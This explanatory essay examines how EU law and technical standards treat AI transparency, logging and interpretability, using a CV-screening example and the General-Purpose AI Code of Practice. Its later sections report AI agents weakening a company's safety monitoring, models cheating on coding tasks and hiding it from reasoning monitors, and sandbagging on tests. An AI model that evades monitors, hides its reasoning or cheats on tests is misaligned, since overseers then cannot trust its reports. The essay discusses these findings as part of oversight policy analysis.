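Two applicants submit almost identical CVs. One scores 81, and the other, who took two years off work, scores 64 and misses the cut-off. The logs record both scores, the instructions include a warning about career breaks, and the Annex IV documentation lists experience among the main factors. An auditor with all three still couldn't tell whether the break caused the 17-point difference, or whether the network uses a break as a sign that the applicant is a mother.

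The vendor could answer part of this with black-box access. It could fill in the missing years, leave the rest of the CV alone, and run the model again. If *f* is the model's score, *x* the real CV and *x*′ the edited one, a new score of 79 would give

effect of the break = *f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*) = 79 − 64 = 15.

So the break would account for most of the difference, but the vendor still wouldn't know how the network gets from a break to a lower score. To find out, it would need to experiment on the network's internals. It could compare CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex, find an activation that carries this information, and overwrite that activation while the network scores the CV with the break. If the 15-point penalty then shrank, this would be evidence that the penalty for a break depends on the applicant's sex.

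The Act doesn't explicitly require either experiment, but it requires the vendor to manage risks and examine its training data for bias, and a careful vendor might run the first experiment for those reasons. Test results for whole groups are less likely to reveal the problem. If one woman in ten had such a break and lost 15 points for it, the average score for women would fall by only 1.5 points.

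### How Article 13 got its wording

In April 2021 the Commission proposed almost the same sentence that is now law, but with "users" instead of "deployers". Both other institutions that had to agree on the Act wanted to change this sentence. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, dropped the phrase about interpreting output. Its version would have enabled users to understand the system and use it appropriately.

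The European Parliament's June 2023 version went much further. It would have enabled providers and users to "reasonably understand the system's functioning". Providers would have had to use "all technical means available", in line with the state of the art, to make a system's output interpretable. Users would have needed to know in general how the system worked so they could explain its decisions to the people affected.

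Under Parliament's text, a regulator could have asked a provider why it had not used a particular interpretability method, and providers would have had to give better answers as research advanced. The negotiators returned to the Commission's sentence instead. They kept an entry similar to Parliament's on a system's ability to explain its output, but qualified it with "where applicable". They also kept a right to an explanation, which was absent from the Commission's proposal, according to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme.

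The legislators had a version that tied "interpret" to technical methods, and they chose a weaker one. This is evidence that the word did not lose its research meaning by accident.

### Whether explanation has replaced transparency

Some legal scholars think the change of meaning went the other way, from AI debates into law. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada argue in *Reclaiming transparency* (2022) that transparency originally meant visibility. In EU law this has long meant access to documents, which lets outsiders see raw information for themselves. They say enthusiasm for explainable AI replaced visibility with communication, where the organisation under scrutiny describes what it has kept hidden. The organisation chooses what to include, and outsiders cannot check whether the description is accurate.

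They compare this with the European Central Bank, which resisted releasing raw information and described transparency as structuring information so the public could understand it. Their main example of the harm is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities used an algorithm that disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Families who were wrongly accused went bankrupt or lost their children to foster care. When victims challenged the system, officials told them they could not access the algorithm's inputs.

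Busuioc and colleagues accept that seeing a neural network does not enable ordinary citizens to understand it, but point out that journalists, scholars and regulators can study what a company discloses and warn everyone else. In the US, for example, researchers found racial bias in a widely used healthcare algorithm. Outsiders without access to a model have to reconstruct it, which is slower and less reliable than studying it directly.

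Critics of disclosure also warn that people will game a system once they know how it works. Busuioc and colleagues answer with Rudin's argument that in a well-designed system, gaming the score means doing what the score is supposed to encourage. An applicant who learns a skill to rank higher doesn't harm the retailer. If applicants can rank higher just by pasting keywords into a CV, the scoring was probably poor already.

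Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues (2023) read the same proposal quite differently in *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act*. They argue that it relied on documentation and human oversight, and neither required explanation techniques nor banned black boxes. Gabriele Mazzini, a co-author, had led the drafting of the proposal at the Commission. The paper's example is software that monitors students during online exams. The researchers think its provider could meet the duties even if nobody can interpret the software's individual decisions.

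The final text mostly supports Panigutti and colleagues. Article 13 requires information about a system as a whole, and its entries on explanation are conditional. It may still require an explanation technique in some cases, because a deployer might be unable to interpret some outputs without one.

The complaint about secrecy is harder to dismiss, because the retailer in the CV example sees only the vendor's instructions, and an applicant might not even see those. Authorities receive the fuller documentation if they ask for it. Disclosure to the public, which is what Busuioc and colleagues mean by transparency, is mostly limited to the entry in the EU database.

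### What eight practitioners said

In *From Regulation to Interaction*, Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025) asked people who work with such rules how they understand them. They contacted 50 candidates and interviewed the eight who agreed between December 2024 and March 2025. All eight were based in Europe and worked in legal, compliance or technical roles. They included a data engineer, two researchers in language processing and the head of an AI training company.

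The interviewees had no shared definition of explainability, and most thought it should depend on the audience and the use. Several complained that the Act does not specify what counts as compliance. One expected "superficial explanations just to meet regulations", and another expected companies to adopt easy but ineffective solutions. Two described a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, which Rudin disputes. They also thought many companies lack staff who can use explanation tools properly.

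The interviewees asked for rules tailored to each sector and for regulatory sandboxes, where systems can be tested under supervision before release. Under the 2026 amendment, each member state has until 2 August 2027 to have a sandbox running. Technical standards are meant to supply much of the missing detail.

Dhaini and colleagues acknowledge that eight people are too few to represent the industry. The questions may also have influenced the answers, because the interview guide described Article 13 as requiring outputs to be "explainable to relevant stakeholders", words that are not in the article. Some of the vagueness the interviewees complained about may come from looking for a duty that the legislators left out. Their worry about box-ticking doesn't depend on the guide's wording, since a provider can write complete instructions that few deployers would understand.

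### The Court of Justice on "the logic involved"

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, including "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated their creditworthiness too low. When the customer asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that result, it cited trade secrecy.

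The Court ruled that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. A complex formula, such as an algorithm, is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. The GDPR requires information to be concise and intelligible, and this right exists so that people can contest a decision, which a customer could not do with pages of mathematics.

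The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. If a company rejects everyone who scores below a cut-off *t*, it looks for a slightly changed set of data *x*′ such that

*f*(*x*) < *t* but *f*(*x*′) ≥ *t*.

The rejected applicant in the CV example could learn that the score was 64, the cut-off was 75, and the same CV without the two-year break would have scored 79. The applicant could use this information to challenge the decision, and the vendor could produce it with black-box access alone. The 2018 paper that proposed the method for the GDPR has "Without Opening the Black Box" in its title.

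The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be accurate, as Phillips and colleagues' principles do. But a company could still mislead with a true explanation, because several changes might each have lifted the applicant above 75 and the company would choose which to mention.

The Court partly addressed this kind of problem when it dealt with trade secrets. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. That provides some of the outside checking that Busuioc and colleagues found missing from the AI Act proposal.

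The ruling does not interpret the AI Act, and the two rights cover different decisions. The GDPR's right mainly covers decisions made solely by automated means, though the Court held in an earlier case that a score can count as such a decision if others rely on it heavily. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the right, so it would matter most if the retailer's recruiters used the ranking but decided for themselves. AlgoSoc's commentary questions how much Article 86 adds to the GDPR but argues that it can still be useful.

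BEUC, a European consumer organisation, campaigned for Article 86. Its paper *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations under the article must also enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A court might well agree and borrow the reasoning from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. But Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, so the retailer could try to answer that the software ranked the applications and a recruiter then preferred candidates with more recent experience.

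## International and European technical standards

The AI Act requires a high-risk system to record events, but most providers have to decide which events matter and what an entry should contain. Technical standards should eventually settle these details. Two committees write many of the AI-specific standards. The international standards organisations ISO and IEC jointly run SC 42. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, run JTC 21, which is also drafting the harmonised standards for the AI Act.

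### How a committee agrees on a standard

The members of both committees are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, which send experts from companies, universities and public agencies. The experts write a draft, and the national bodies then comment and vote on it. At ISO, a draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The experts revise the draft in response to comments, and a final draft often goes to a second vote. European drafts go through a similar round, called an enquiry.

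Under the Vienna Agreement of 1991, ISO and CEN avoid writing two standards on the same problem. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes how this works for logging. The international committee writes the technical specification, and the European committee adds a standard that connects it to the AI Act.

Outsiders can find this work hard to follow. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) states that ongoing projects are confidential, although every European standard goes through a public enquiry before adoption. Some national bodies let registered users read a draft during the enquiry, but a copy usually costs money. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the 24-page German edition of the European draft on logging, costs at least €90.50. Standards bodies hold the copyright and get part of their income from sales.

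Unlike most ISO/IEC standards, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), known as ISO/IEC 22989, is free. Anyone can look up what SC 42 means by "transparency", but may have to pay to find out what counts as evidence of it under a standard. Harmonised standards might also become free to read, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2024, in a case about toy safety, that they form part of EU law and that the public interest in seeing them can outweigh copyright.

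### Three sets of definitions

SC 42 has published three documents on the vocabulary of transparency and explanation. ISO/IEC 22989 is the general glossary. ISO/IEC TS 6254, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025), is a guide to explanation methods. ISO/IEC 12792 lists the information that an organisation might disclose about an AI system. CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2025) reproduces ISO/IEC 12792 unchanged as a European standard.

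| Word | ISO/IEC 22989 | TS 6254 | ISO/IEC 12792 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | "appropriate information about the system is made available to relevant stakeholders" | The same, but with "communicated" instead of "made available" | As in 22989 |
| Explainability | The system can express the important factors behind its results in a way people understand | A particular audience can comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour | No definition of its own |
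| Interpretability | No entry | Not distinguished from explainability | No definition of its own |

Like NIST, all three documents treat transparency as passing on information. The small change from "made available" to "communicated" could matter, because a company can make information available by putting a manual on its website, while "communicated" suggests that somebody received it.

ISO/IEC 12792 sorts disclosures into four groups: a system's context, the system itself, its models and its datasets. The group on models covers what the document calls the "internal functioning of the system". It includes the type of technology, the algorithm, the procedure for building the model, the hyperparameters (settings that developers choose before training) and the computing hardware. None of these entries covers what the trained model computes. No disclosure suits every case, and an organisation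 can weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each.

TS 6254 is closer to the research literature. It defines "intrinsic interpretability" as having criteria and a decision process that are intelligible from the model's structure or content. SC 42 adds that a structure of millions of parameters usually isn't intelligible, even to someone who can see all of it. A large language model would therefore normally not meet this definition, even if its developer published the weights.

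However, the same document defines an explanation more permissively than many researchers would accept. An explanation can express either a rationale, which identifies what affected the system's decision, or a justification, which only has to be a sufficient reason for that decision. Suppose the CV-screening network from the previous section rejects an applicant because of a career break, and the applicant also lacks a licence that the job requires. The missing licence would justify the rejection, so telling the applicant about it would count as an explanation under TS 6254, although it had no effect on the score. That explanation would not meet NIST's principle of explanation accuracy, or the Court of Justice's requirement to explain the principles "actually applied".

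Like NIST, the ISO/IEC subcommittee SC 42 starts from what users need, so it accepts that an explanation for a loan applicant can put comprehension ahead of faithfulness to a system's inner workings. TS 6254 also offers practical guidance on complying with legal requirements "labelled one way or another". That may be why SC 42 uses "explainability" as an umbrella term and doesn't try to settle which word is correct.

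Other standards experts are still debating the terms. Notes on the AI Standards Hub, a British website, include a proposal to define interpretability as how easily a stakeholder can understand a system's objective, the reasons for its behaviour and whether it is working as intended. This would be much more demanding than TS 6254 if "objective" meant what a model has learned to pursue, but it could also just mean the purpose stated in the manual.

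### What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks

ISO/IEC 42001 is the standard companies are most likely to advertise, because they can get a certificate for it. A company hires a certification body, not ISO, to audit its practices against the standard and issue the certificate. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is an identical national edition of the standard.

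The subject of the audit is a management system, meaning an organisation's policies, roles and processes for AI. Among other things, the auditor looks for:

- an AI policy from top management, and a written scope that says which activities the system covers
- a risk assessment process, with the organisation's own criteria for acceptable risk
- assessments of how its AI systems could affect individuals and society
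- evidence that staff are competent
- results of internal audits and management reviews
- records of failures to meet the requirements, and of what the organisation did about them.

The standard also has an annex of 38 controls, which are measures for managing risk. An organisation writes a "statement of applicability" that lists the controls it needs and justifies what it has included and excluded. It can leave out a control if its own risk assessment found the control unnecessary.

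Under one control, the organisation decides at which stages to keep event logs, but it must keep them "at the minimum when the AI system is in use". *AI system recording of event logs*, a page by the British consultancy AvISO, gives the accompanying guidance. Logs can include the time of each use, the data the system worked on, and outputs outside its intended range. An organisation can depart from these suggestions without giving reasons in its statement.

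Four more controls concern information for "interested parties", such as customers, regulators and people whom the system affects. The organisation has to:

- give users the information they need
- provide a way to report harmful effects
- plan how it will tell users about incidents
- work out and document its obligations to report information about the system.

AvISO's *Information for interested parties* lists test records, impact assessments, justifications for the choice of algorithm, and logs among the information that can be shared. None of the four controls requires an explanation of an individual output. For SC 42, a lack of transparency or explainability may call for different safeguards, so a company can be certified while using a model that nobody understands.

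A certificate is evidence that an organisation had the required processes, within the scope it chose, when the auditors visited. Certification has some value because an auditor can find that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, or never checked whether a safeguard worked. But the company sets its own criteria for risk. The CV-screening vendor could decide to accept a gap of up to two points between men's and women's average scores. If it then measured a gap of 1.5 points and recorded the result, it could pass the audit even if its network took 15 points from every woman with a career break.

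An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also doesn't show that a company complies with the AI Act. European bodies have adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a regional standard, and SIST's *Information technology* (2026) is the Slovenian edition, but adoption alone gives no presumption of conformity with the Act. JTC 21 has drafted a separate standard, EN 18286, on quality management for the Act.

### The logging drafts

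JTC 21 originally planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight in one standard, prEN 18229-1 ("prEN" marks a European draft). Serbia's standards institute still listed it that way in 2025 (ISS, 2025). The committee has since split it into three parts, and only logging remains in Part 1. CEN-CENELEC now lists transparency as Part 2. DIN once used that number for accuracy and robustness in its *AI trustworthiness framework* listing, so older references to "Part 2" may refer to those topics. Human oversight is Part 3, and DIN collected comments on it until 7 October 2026.

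Part 1 went to a 12-week vote on 28 May 2026, according to ISS (2026). The international logging standard it draws on, ISO/IEC 24970, was slightly further ahead and had reached its final draft by June. Smith pointed out that neither was finished. European publication is planned for 30 May 2027 for Part 1 and 14 June 2027 for ISO/IEC 24970, about six months before the AI Act's duties start for recruitment tools and other Annex III uses. Part 1 would give a presumption of conformity only after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal.

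Part 1 of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* would require a provider to decide how much traceability its system needs, based on the harm the system could do. If the harm is irreversible, the provider would have to keep logs until someone could identify the harm and attribute it to its source. This could take far longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum.

The draft also defines safety unusually broadly, as protection from harm caused by the use of an AI system. Harm includes interference with fundamental rights, whether physical, psychological, societal or economic. A discriminatory hiring tool would therefore be unsafe under this definition, even though it endangers nobody's health. The draft's definition is broader than both NIST's definition and the AI Act's "safety component", and closer to the meaning that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend.

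### What a log entry can and cannot show

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the November 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, lists five typical parts of a log entry. For the rejected applicant in the CV example, they might look like this, with invented details:

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | 14 February 2028, 09:31:07 UTC |
| Source | Ranking model, version 3.2 |
| Type of event | Model produced a score |
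| Content | Job 4417; applicant 20931; reference to the CV file; score 64; cut-off 75 |
| Severity | Routine |

Other events that can trigger an entry include software errors, unusual inputs, suspected attacks, signs of unwanted bias and human interventions. The provider selects the relevant events according to risk and must explain and justify its criteria in the technical documentation.

An investigator could use such entries to establish that the system ran, which version produced the score and whether a recruiter changed it. This is roughly what the European draft means by traceability under Article 12. A provider or authority should be able to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The CV tool would pass because it was the right version and was ranking job applicants, as the vendor intended.

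The entry doesn't show why the applicant scored 64, because nobody has run the model on the same CV without the career break. An investigator with thousands of entries could compare applicants with and without breaks, but the two groups would probably also differ in age, experience and job history.

The log makes it easier to run that test later if the vendor has kept the CV and the exact version of the model. Logs without the corresponding weights would be much less useful for this.

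A provider could also log the activations themselves, since the draft allows for snapshots of a model's state, but the amount of data would be a problem. A language model with 80 layers and 8,192 activations per layer computes 80 × 8,192 = 655,360 activations for every token. At two bytes per activation, the log for a 1,000-token answer would take up about 1.3 gigabytes. Even a complete record would not replace experiments such as activation patching. A log of the model's chain of thought would be far smaller, but it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

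These logging requirements assume that the logging component keeps working. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its AI agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 requires providers to document what happens when logging fails, for example if the log's memory fills up, and it has a clause on monitoring the logging component for anomalies. But it allows that component to be either part of the AI system or separate from it. For an agent that can change files and settings, a separate component that the agent cannot modify seems much safer.

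### Transparency by degrees

IEEE, an international engineering association, took a different approach in IEEE 7001, its 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. It grades transparency from 0 to 5, separately for each audience. The audiences include users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and expert witnesses. For users, the levels are roughly:

1. The user gets a manual with examples of how the system should behave.
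2. The user gets interactive training.
3. The user can ask why the system has just done something.
4. The user can ask what it would do in a hypothetical situation.
5. The system explains its behaviour continuously and adapts the explanation to the user.

A tester can check most of these by trying the system. The CV tool's instructions might earn level 1 for the retailer's recruiters. At level 4, a recruiter could ask how the applicant would have scored without the career break and be told 79. If a buyer wrote "level 4 for users" into a contract, both sides would have a fairly good idea of what the vendor had to build, and a much clearer one than the AI Act's phrase "sufficiently transparent" would give them.

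The IEEE standard's levels mainly describe what people can find out from a system, and they don't require a mechanistic account. Its definition of transparency requires the information to be honest and relevant to the causes of the behaviour, but checking that a system answers "why?" is easier than checking that the answer is true. The standard also leaves the choice of level to whoever applies it.

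### Comparability, and who makes the choices

The strongest argument for standards is that they let different people repeat the same check. ISO/IEC 42001 requires risk assessments that can produce "consistent, valid and comparable results". Similarly, an investigator who has learned to read one vendor's logs should be able to read another's. Shared definitions also help along a supply chain. Under ISO/IEC 12792, a company that builds a product on someone else's general-purpose model can refer to the developer's documentation and add only what is new.

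This works better for formats than for thresholds, since each certified company still sets its own criteria for risk.

Critics object to who writes the standards. Committee work takes years, and large companies can pay staff to do it. In a January 2025 report, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that more than half of JTC 21's members came from companies or consultancies. Membership figures don't measure influence, and a committee writing a logging standard needs the expertise of engineers who build AI systems. But trade unions and consumer groups have fewer people to send, and they have more trouble getting outside help because early drafts are confidential.

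The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021 that the AI Act would leave value-laden decisions to standards bodies with little experience of fundamental rights. The logging drafts involve several such decisions. One is whether losing a job opportunity is an irreversible harm, which affects how long a vendor must keep the logs. Another is when a possible bias is serious enough to record. The drafts leave much of this to the provider, which must justify its logging criteria in the technical documentation. An authority can read and reject that justification, but the applicant with the career break will probably never see it.

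## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Most of the leading Western developers have agreed to follow these rules through a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while its third and last chapter, on safety and security, is only for the few providers of the most advanced models. The Act describes these models as having "systemic risk" because their capabilities could cause large-scale harm, for instance to public health or security.

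Signing the Code is voluntary, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a provider that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance by other means. For signatories, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the Code. But the Code offers less protection than a harmonised standard would, because it gives no presumption of conformity. Its objectives state that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act.

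The European Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The list includes no major Chinese developer. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show another way that it meets the transparency duties. Meta refused to sign. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, cited legal uncertainties and measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*.

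### The transparency chapter

Oliver and Bommasani's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* turns the Act's transparency duties into a form. A provider completes the form when it puts a model on the EU market, updates it when the model changes, and keeps earlier versions until ten years after the model's release. Crosses beside each field show which of three audiences the information is for: the Commission's AI Office, national authorities, and "downstream providers" (companies that build products on the model).

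The audiences get different amounts of detail. For a model with 73 billion parameters, some of the entries would look like this:

| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, in about 20 words | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | 73 billion | 50–100 billion | 50–100 billion |
| Computation used in training | 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations | About 10²⁵ operations | No |
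| Types and sources of data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training process and the reasons for key choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Measures to detect bias in the training data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Energy used in training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardware and software needed to run the model | No | No | Yes |

The form has no field for what the trained model computes. The closest field is on the training process, and it covers what the model "is designed to optimise for" and, where applicable, "the relevance of different parameters". This is almost the same wording as in Annex IV for high-risk systems, and a provider can again answer without studying the trained model. In the form's sample answer, the developer trains a model to predict the next word and then trains it further on human preferences "to align the model with human values". Many developers could truthfully write something similar, but it would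 describe the purpose of the training and would still be true if the training had failed.

Downstream providers should receive the fields meant for them without asking. The AI Office has to request information, stating the legal basis and purpose, and can ask only for what is strictly necessary for its work. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office. This chapter requires providers to publish only contact details for requests. Oliver and Bommasani encourage providers to consider publishing more, and the Act separately requires a public summary of the training data. "Transparency" in this chapter means keeping records, supplying some of them to downstream providers, and giving others to regulators on request.

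If the CV-screening vendor built its tool on another company's general-purpose model, it would learn what types of data the developer used and how the developer cleaned them. It would have to ask what the developer had done to detect bias, which is one of the main risks of a recruitment tool. The vendor could request more information if it needed it to understand the model's limits or comply with the Act. The developer would normally have 14 days to reply and could do so by just sending another document.

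Rishi Bommasani previously led the first edition of the transparency index that Wan and colleagues updated in 2025. Like the index, the form treats transparency as a set of disclosures, but the index gives credit for public disclosure, while most of the form is confidential.

### Safety as acceptable risk

The safety chapter is much longer and more demanding. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments. A signatory must write a framework for managing systemic risks, identify each model's risks, test for them, and decide whether they are acceptable. It may proceed with developing, releasing or using the model only if the risks are acceptable.

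Every signatory must consider four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour
- loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

Preventing loss of control is close to what alignment researchers mean by safety. The Code's safety chapter lists misalignment with human intent, power-seeking and deception among the possible causes of this risk. Its definition of deception includes deliberately underperforming when a model recognises that it is being tested. Unlike NIST's generative AI profile, the Code requires the largest developers to plan for some speculative risks from future systems. Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so the chapter's idea of safety isn't limited to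 catastrophes.

As under NIST's framework, the company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it has less freedom. For each of the four risks, it must define measurable levels based at least partly on what the model can do, including one that the model hasn't reached. It must also add a safety margin and justify its criteria to the AI Office.

The chapter treats "security" separately, as protection against theft of the model and unauthorised access to it. Unlike *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, the Code classes some misbehaviour by models as a security problem. A model that copied its own weights to an outside computer would count as an insider threat, as a dishonest employee would.

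### The missing word

The safety chapter never uses the word "interpretability". Measure 3.2, which covers testing, gives examples of evaluation methods. They include question-and-answer sets, benchmarks, red-teaming (attempts to make a model misbehave), simulations, and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. The measure also mentions "model organisms", models that researchers train to have a flaw so that they can study it. None of the examples is a method for examining a model's internals, though researchers could use such a method on a model organism.

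The word "explainability" appears once in the Code, in Appendix 1.3.3, which lists "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" as a potential source of systemic risk, along with others such as poor security and a large number of users. The glossary defines neither explainability nor transparency. A signatory has to consider the listed sources when identifying its model's risks, so it should at least ask whether its inability to explain the model makes some other risk worse. It doesn't have to make the model more explainable, and could decide that other safeguards are sufficient or that the level of explainability is already "appropriate".

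Before the Code was final, one participant in an online forum regretted that the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) did not address interpretability. Another replied that a code based on outcomes should not prescribe immature techniques.

There is a good case for the reply, because interpretability findings can still conflict, as Lan and colleagues point out. If the Code had required a circuit analysis of every frontier model, companies might have filed whichever analysis was easiest to produce, and the AI Office would have had trouble telling good analyses from bad ones.

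The Code is only partly based on outcomes. In the third draft, the chairs left out key performance indicators and "sharpened" the reporting commitments instead, which shifted the emphasis towards documentation. The final text also contains detailed rules about process, such as giving evaluators at least 20 business days for most tests. The drafters were also willing to mention immature techniques. Measure 5.1 lists "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" as an example of a safety mitigation, although these are arguably further from practical use on frontier models than interpretability is. The drafters could have added interpretability to Measure 3.2 as an example too, without requiring anyone to use it.

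The omission may matter less than it seems, because Measure 3.2 requires evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, beyond best practice. If examining activations became the most reliable way to tell whether a model was hiding a dangerous capability, signatories might have to do it even if the Code's text did not change. The European Parliament's rejected 2023 amendment on high-risk systems would have worked similarly.

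Appendix 3.2 could already have this effect, because it requires state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers. The AI Office could ask a developer why it hadn't suppressed its model's recognition of tests, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The developer might answer that it relied on fine-tuning and prompt engineering, which the appendix gives as examples, or that one company's experiment doesn't establish the state of the art. It is harder to say whether regulators could go further and demand a mechanistic account.

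### What evaluators are allowed to see

Appendix 3.4 of the Code covers white-box access. Teams that test a model must have adequate access to it, "including, as appropriate," its activations, gradients, raw output scores and chains of thought. They should also get a version with the fewest safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. Appendix 3.5 extends this to independent outside evaluators.

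The glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, so access to activations is more than a suggestion. But it defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, and the company makes that judgement first. The company can also consider the risk that wider access makes the model easier to steal. A company that gave evaluators only the model's outputs would have to describe that access in its report to the AI Office, which could then object.

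A signatory can sometimes do without outside evaluators, for example if the model is no riskier than one the signatory has already assessed, or if the signatory searched early and found nobody qualified. After release, the signatory must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, a version with fewer safeguards, and any available chains of thought, but the Code does not list activations.

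Because "adequate" and "appropriate" are vague, Charnock and colleagues (2026) proposed three access levels in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal |
| AL2 | Grey-box, between black-box and white-box | Substantial |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive |

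The levels are a vocabulary for describing access and aren't part of the Code. An evaluator at AL1 could ask a model for help with a dangerous task and score its replies, but would normally need AL3 for activation patching. If a developer reported "AL1 for three weeks", the AI Office would know that the evaluators couldn't have checked a claim about the model's internals.

The AI Office is now working on both evaluators' access and their qualifications. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a July 2026 workshop, attended by experts from 19 organisations, about scoring evaluators for their expertise and independence. A second workshop, in January 2027, will discuss "embedded evaluation", in which outsiders work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. The Commission's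 *Call for participants* suggests that these evaluators might see unreleased models, training data, logs and incident records. It doesn't mention activations or weights, but access to internal models could presumably include them.

### Reasoning traces as a substitute

The safety chapter mentions activations once, and a model's written reasoning in five separate provisions. Besides giving evaluators access to chains of thought, Samwald and colleagues suggest that companies:

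- monitor chains of thought that are hidden from users
- filter out training data that could make the written reasoning unfaithful
- tell the AI Office if a model's reasoning becomes harder for people to read.

The fifth provision is the glossary entry for "internal validity", which roughly means that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. One way to demonstrate this is with "transparency-increasing techniques", such as reasoning traces that are legible and "representative of the model's 'inner workings'". In this one entry, "transparency" means almost what Lipton meant by it. An evaluator can check legibility by reading the trace, but needs an experiment to check whether the trace represents the model's computation.

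One such experiment uses hints. A researcher gives a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. The researcher can then calculate

faithfulness = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all switched answers.

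If hints changed 50 answers and the model mentioned the hint in 15 of them, the score would be 30%. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) reports experiments of this kind, in which the models usually didn't mention the hint. Their explanations could be legible and still omit the reason for the answer.

The same year, OpenAI researchers found that reading a model's reasoning helped them catch it cheating on programming tasks. But when they trained the model not to write about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. The Code partly covers this risk by requiring signatories to report the limits of their safety measures. Its example is training that makes bad behaviour harder to detect later.

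More recent evidence suggests that written reasoning is becoming less complete as models improve. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that a model's ability to reason without writing anything down closely follows improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. In December, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that recent models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to.

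The traces are still useful. If a trace includes a plan to fail a test on purpose, the developer has good reason to investigate. A trace with no such plan is weaker evidence, since the model might have failed on purpose without writing the plan down. The UK institute found that no other method can fully replace visible reasoning yet, so the drafters' preference for it was reasonable in 2025 and probably still is.

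A company could satisfy an evaluator with only the easier half of the glossary's example, by showing pages of clear reasoning without ever testing whether the model's answers depend on it. The duty to report changes has a similar gap. Measure 7.5 gives the example of a chain of thought that becomes "less legible by humans", but the recent findings are largely about reasoning that doesn't appear in the text at all. A company could read the example narrowly and report nothing. However, the measure covers any information the AI Office needs to understand material changes in risk, which would seem to include the fact that a model no longer needs to write down its reasoning.

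### What companies report, keep and publish

The Code's evidence of safety is mostly written. A signatory produces three sets of records, with different readers:

| Record | Main contents | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Model Report (Measures 7.1–7.5) | The model's design and intended behaviour, test results, safeguards and their limits, and the reasons for considering the risks acceptable | The AI Office, normally by the release date and without redactions |
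| Additional documentation (Measure 10.1) | Detailed descriptions of the architecture, tests and safeguards, and records of key decisions | The AI Office, on request |
| Public summary (Measure 10.2) | High-level results of the risk assessment and the safeguards used | Anyone, if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |

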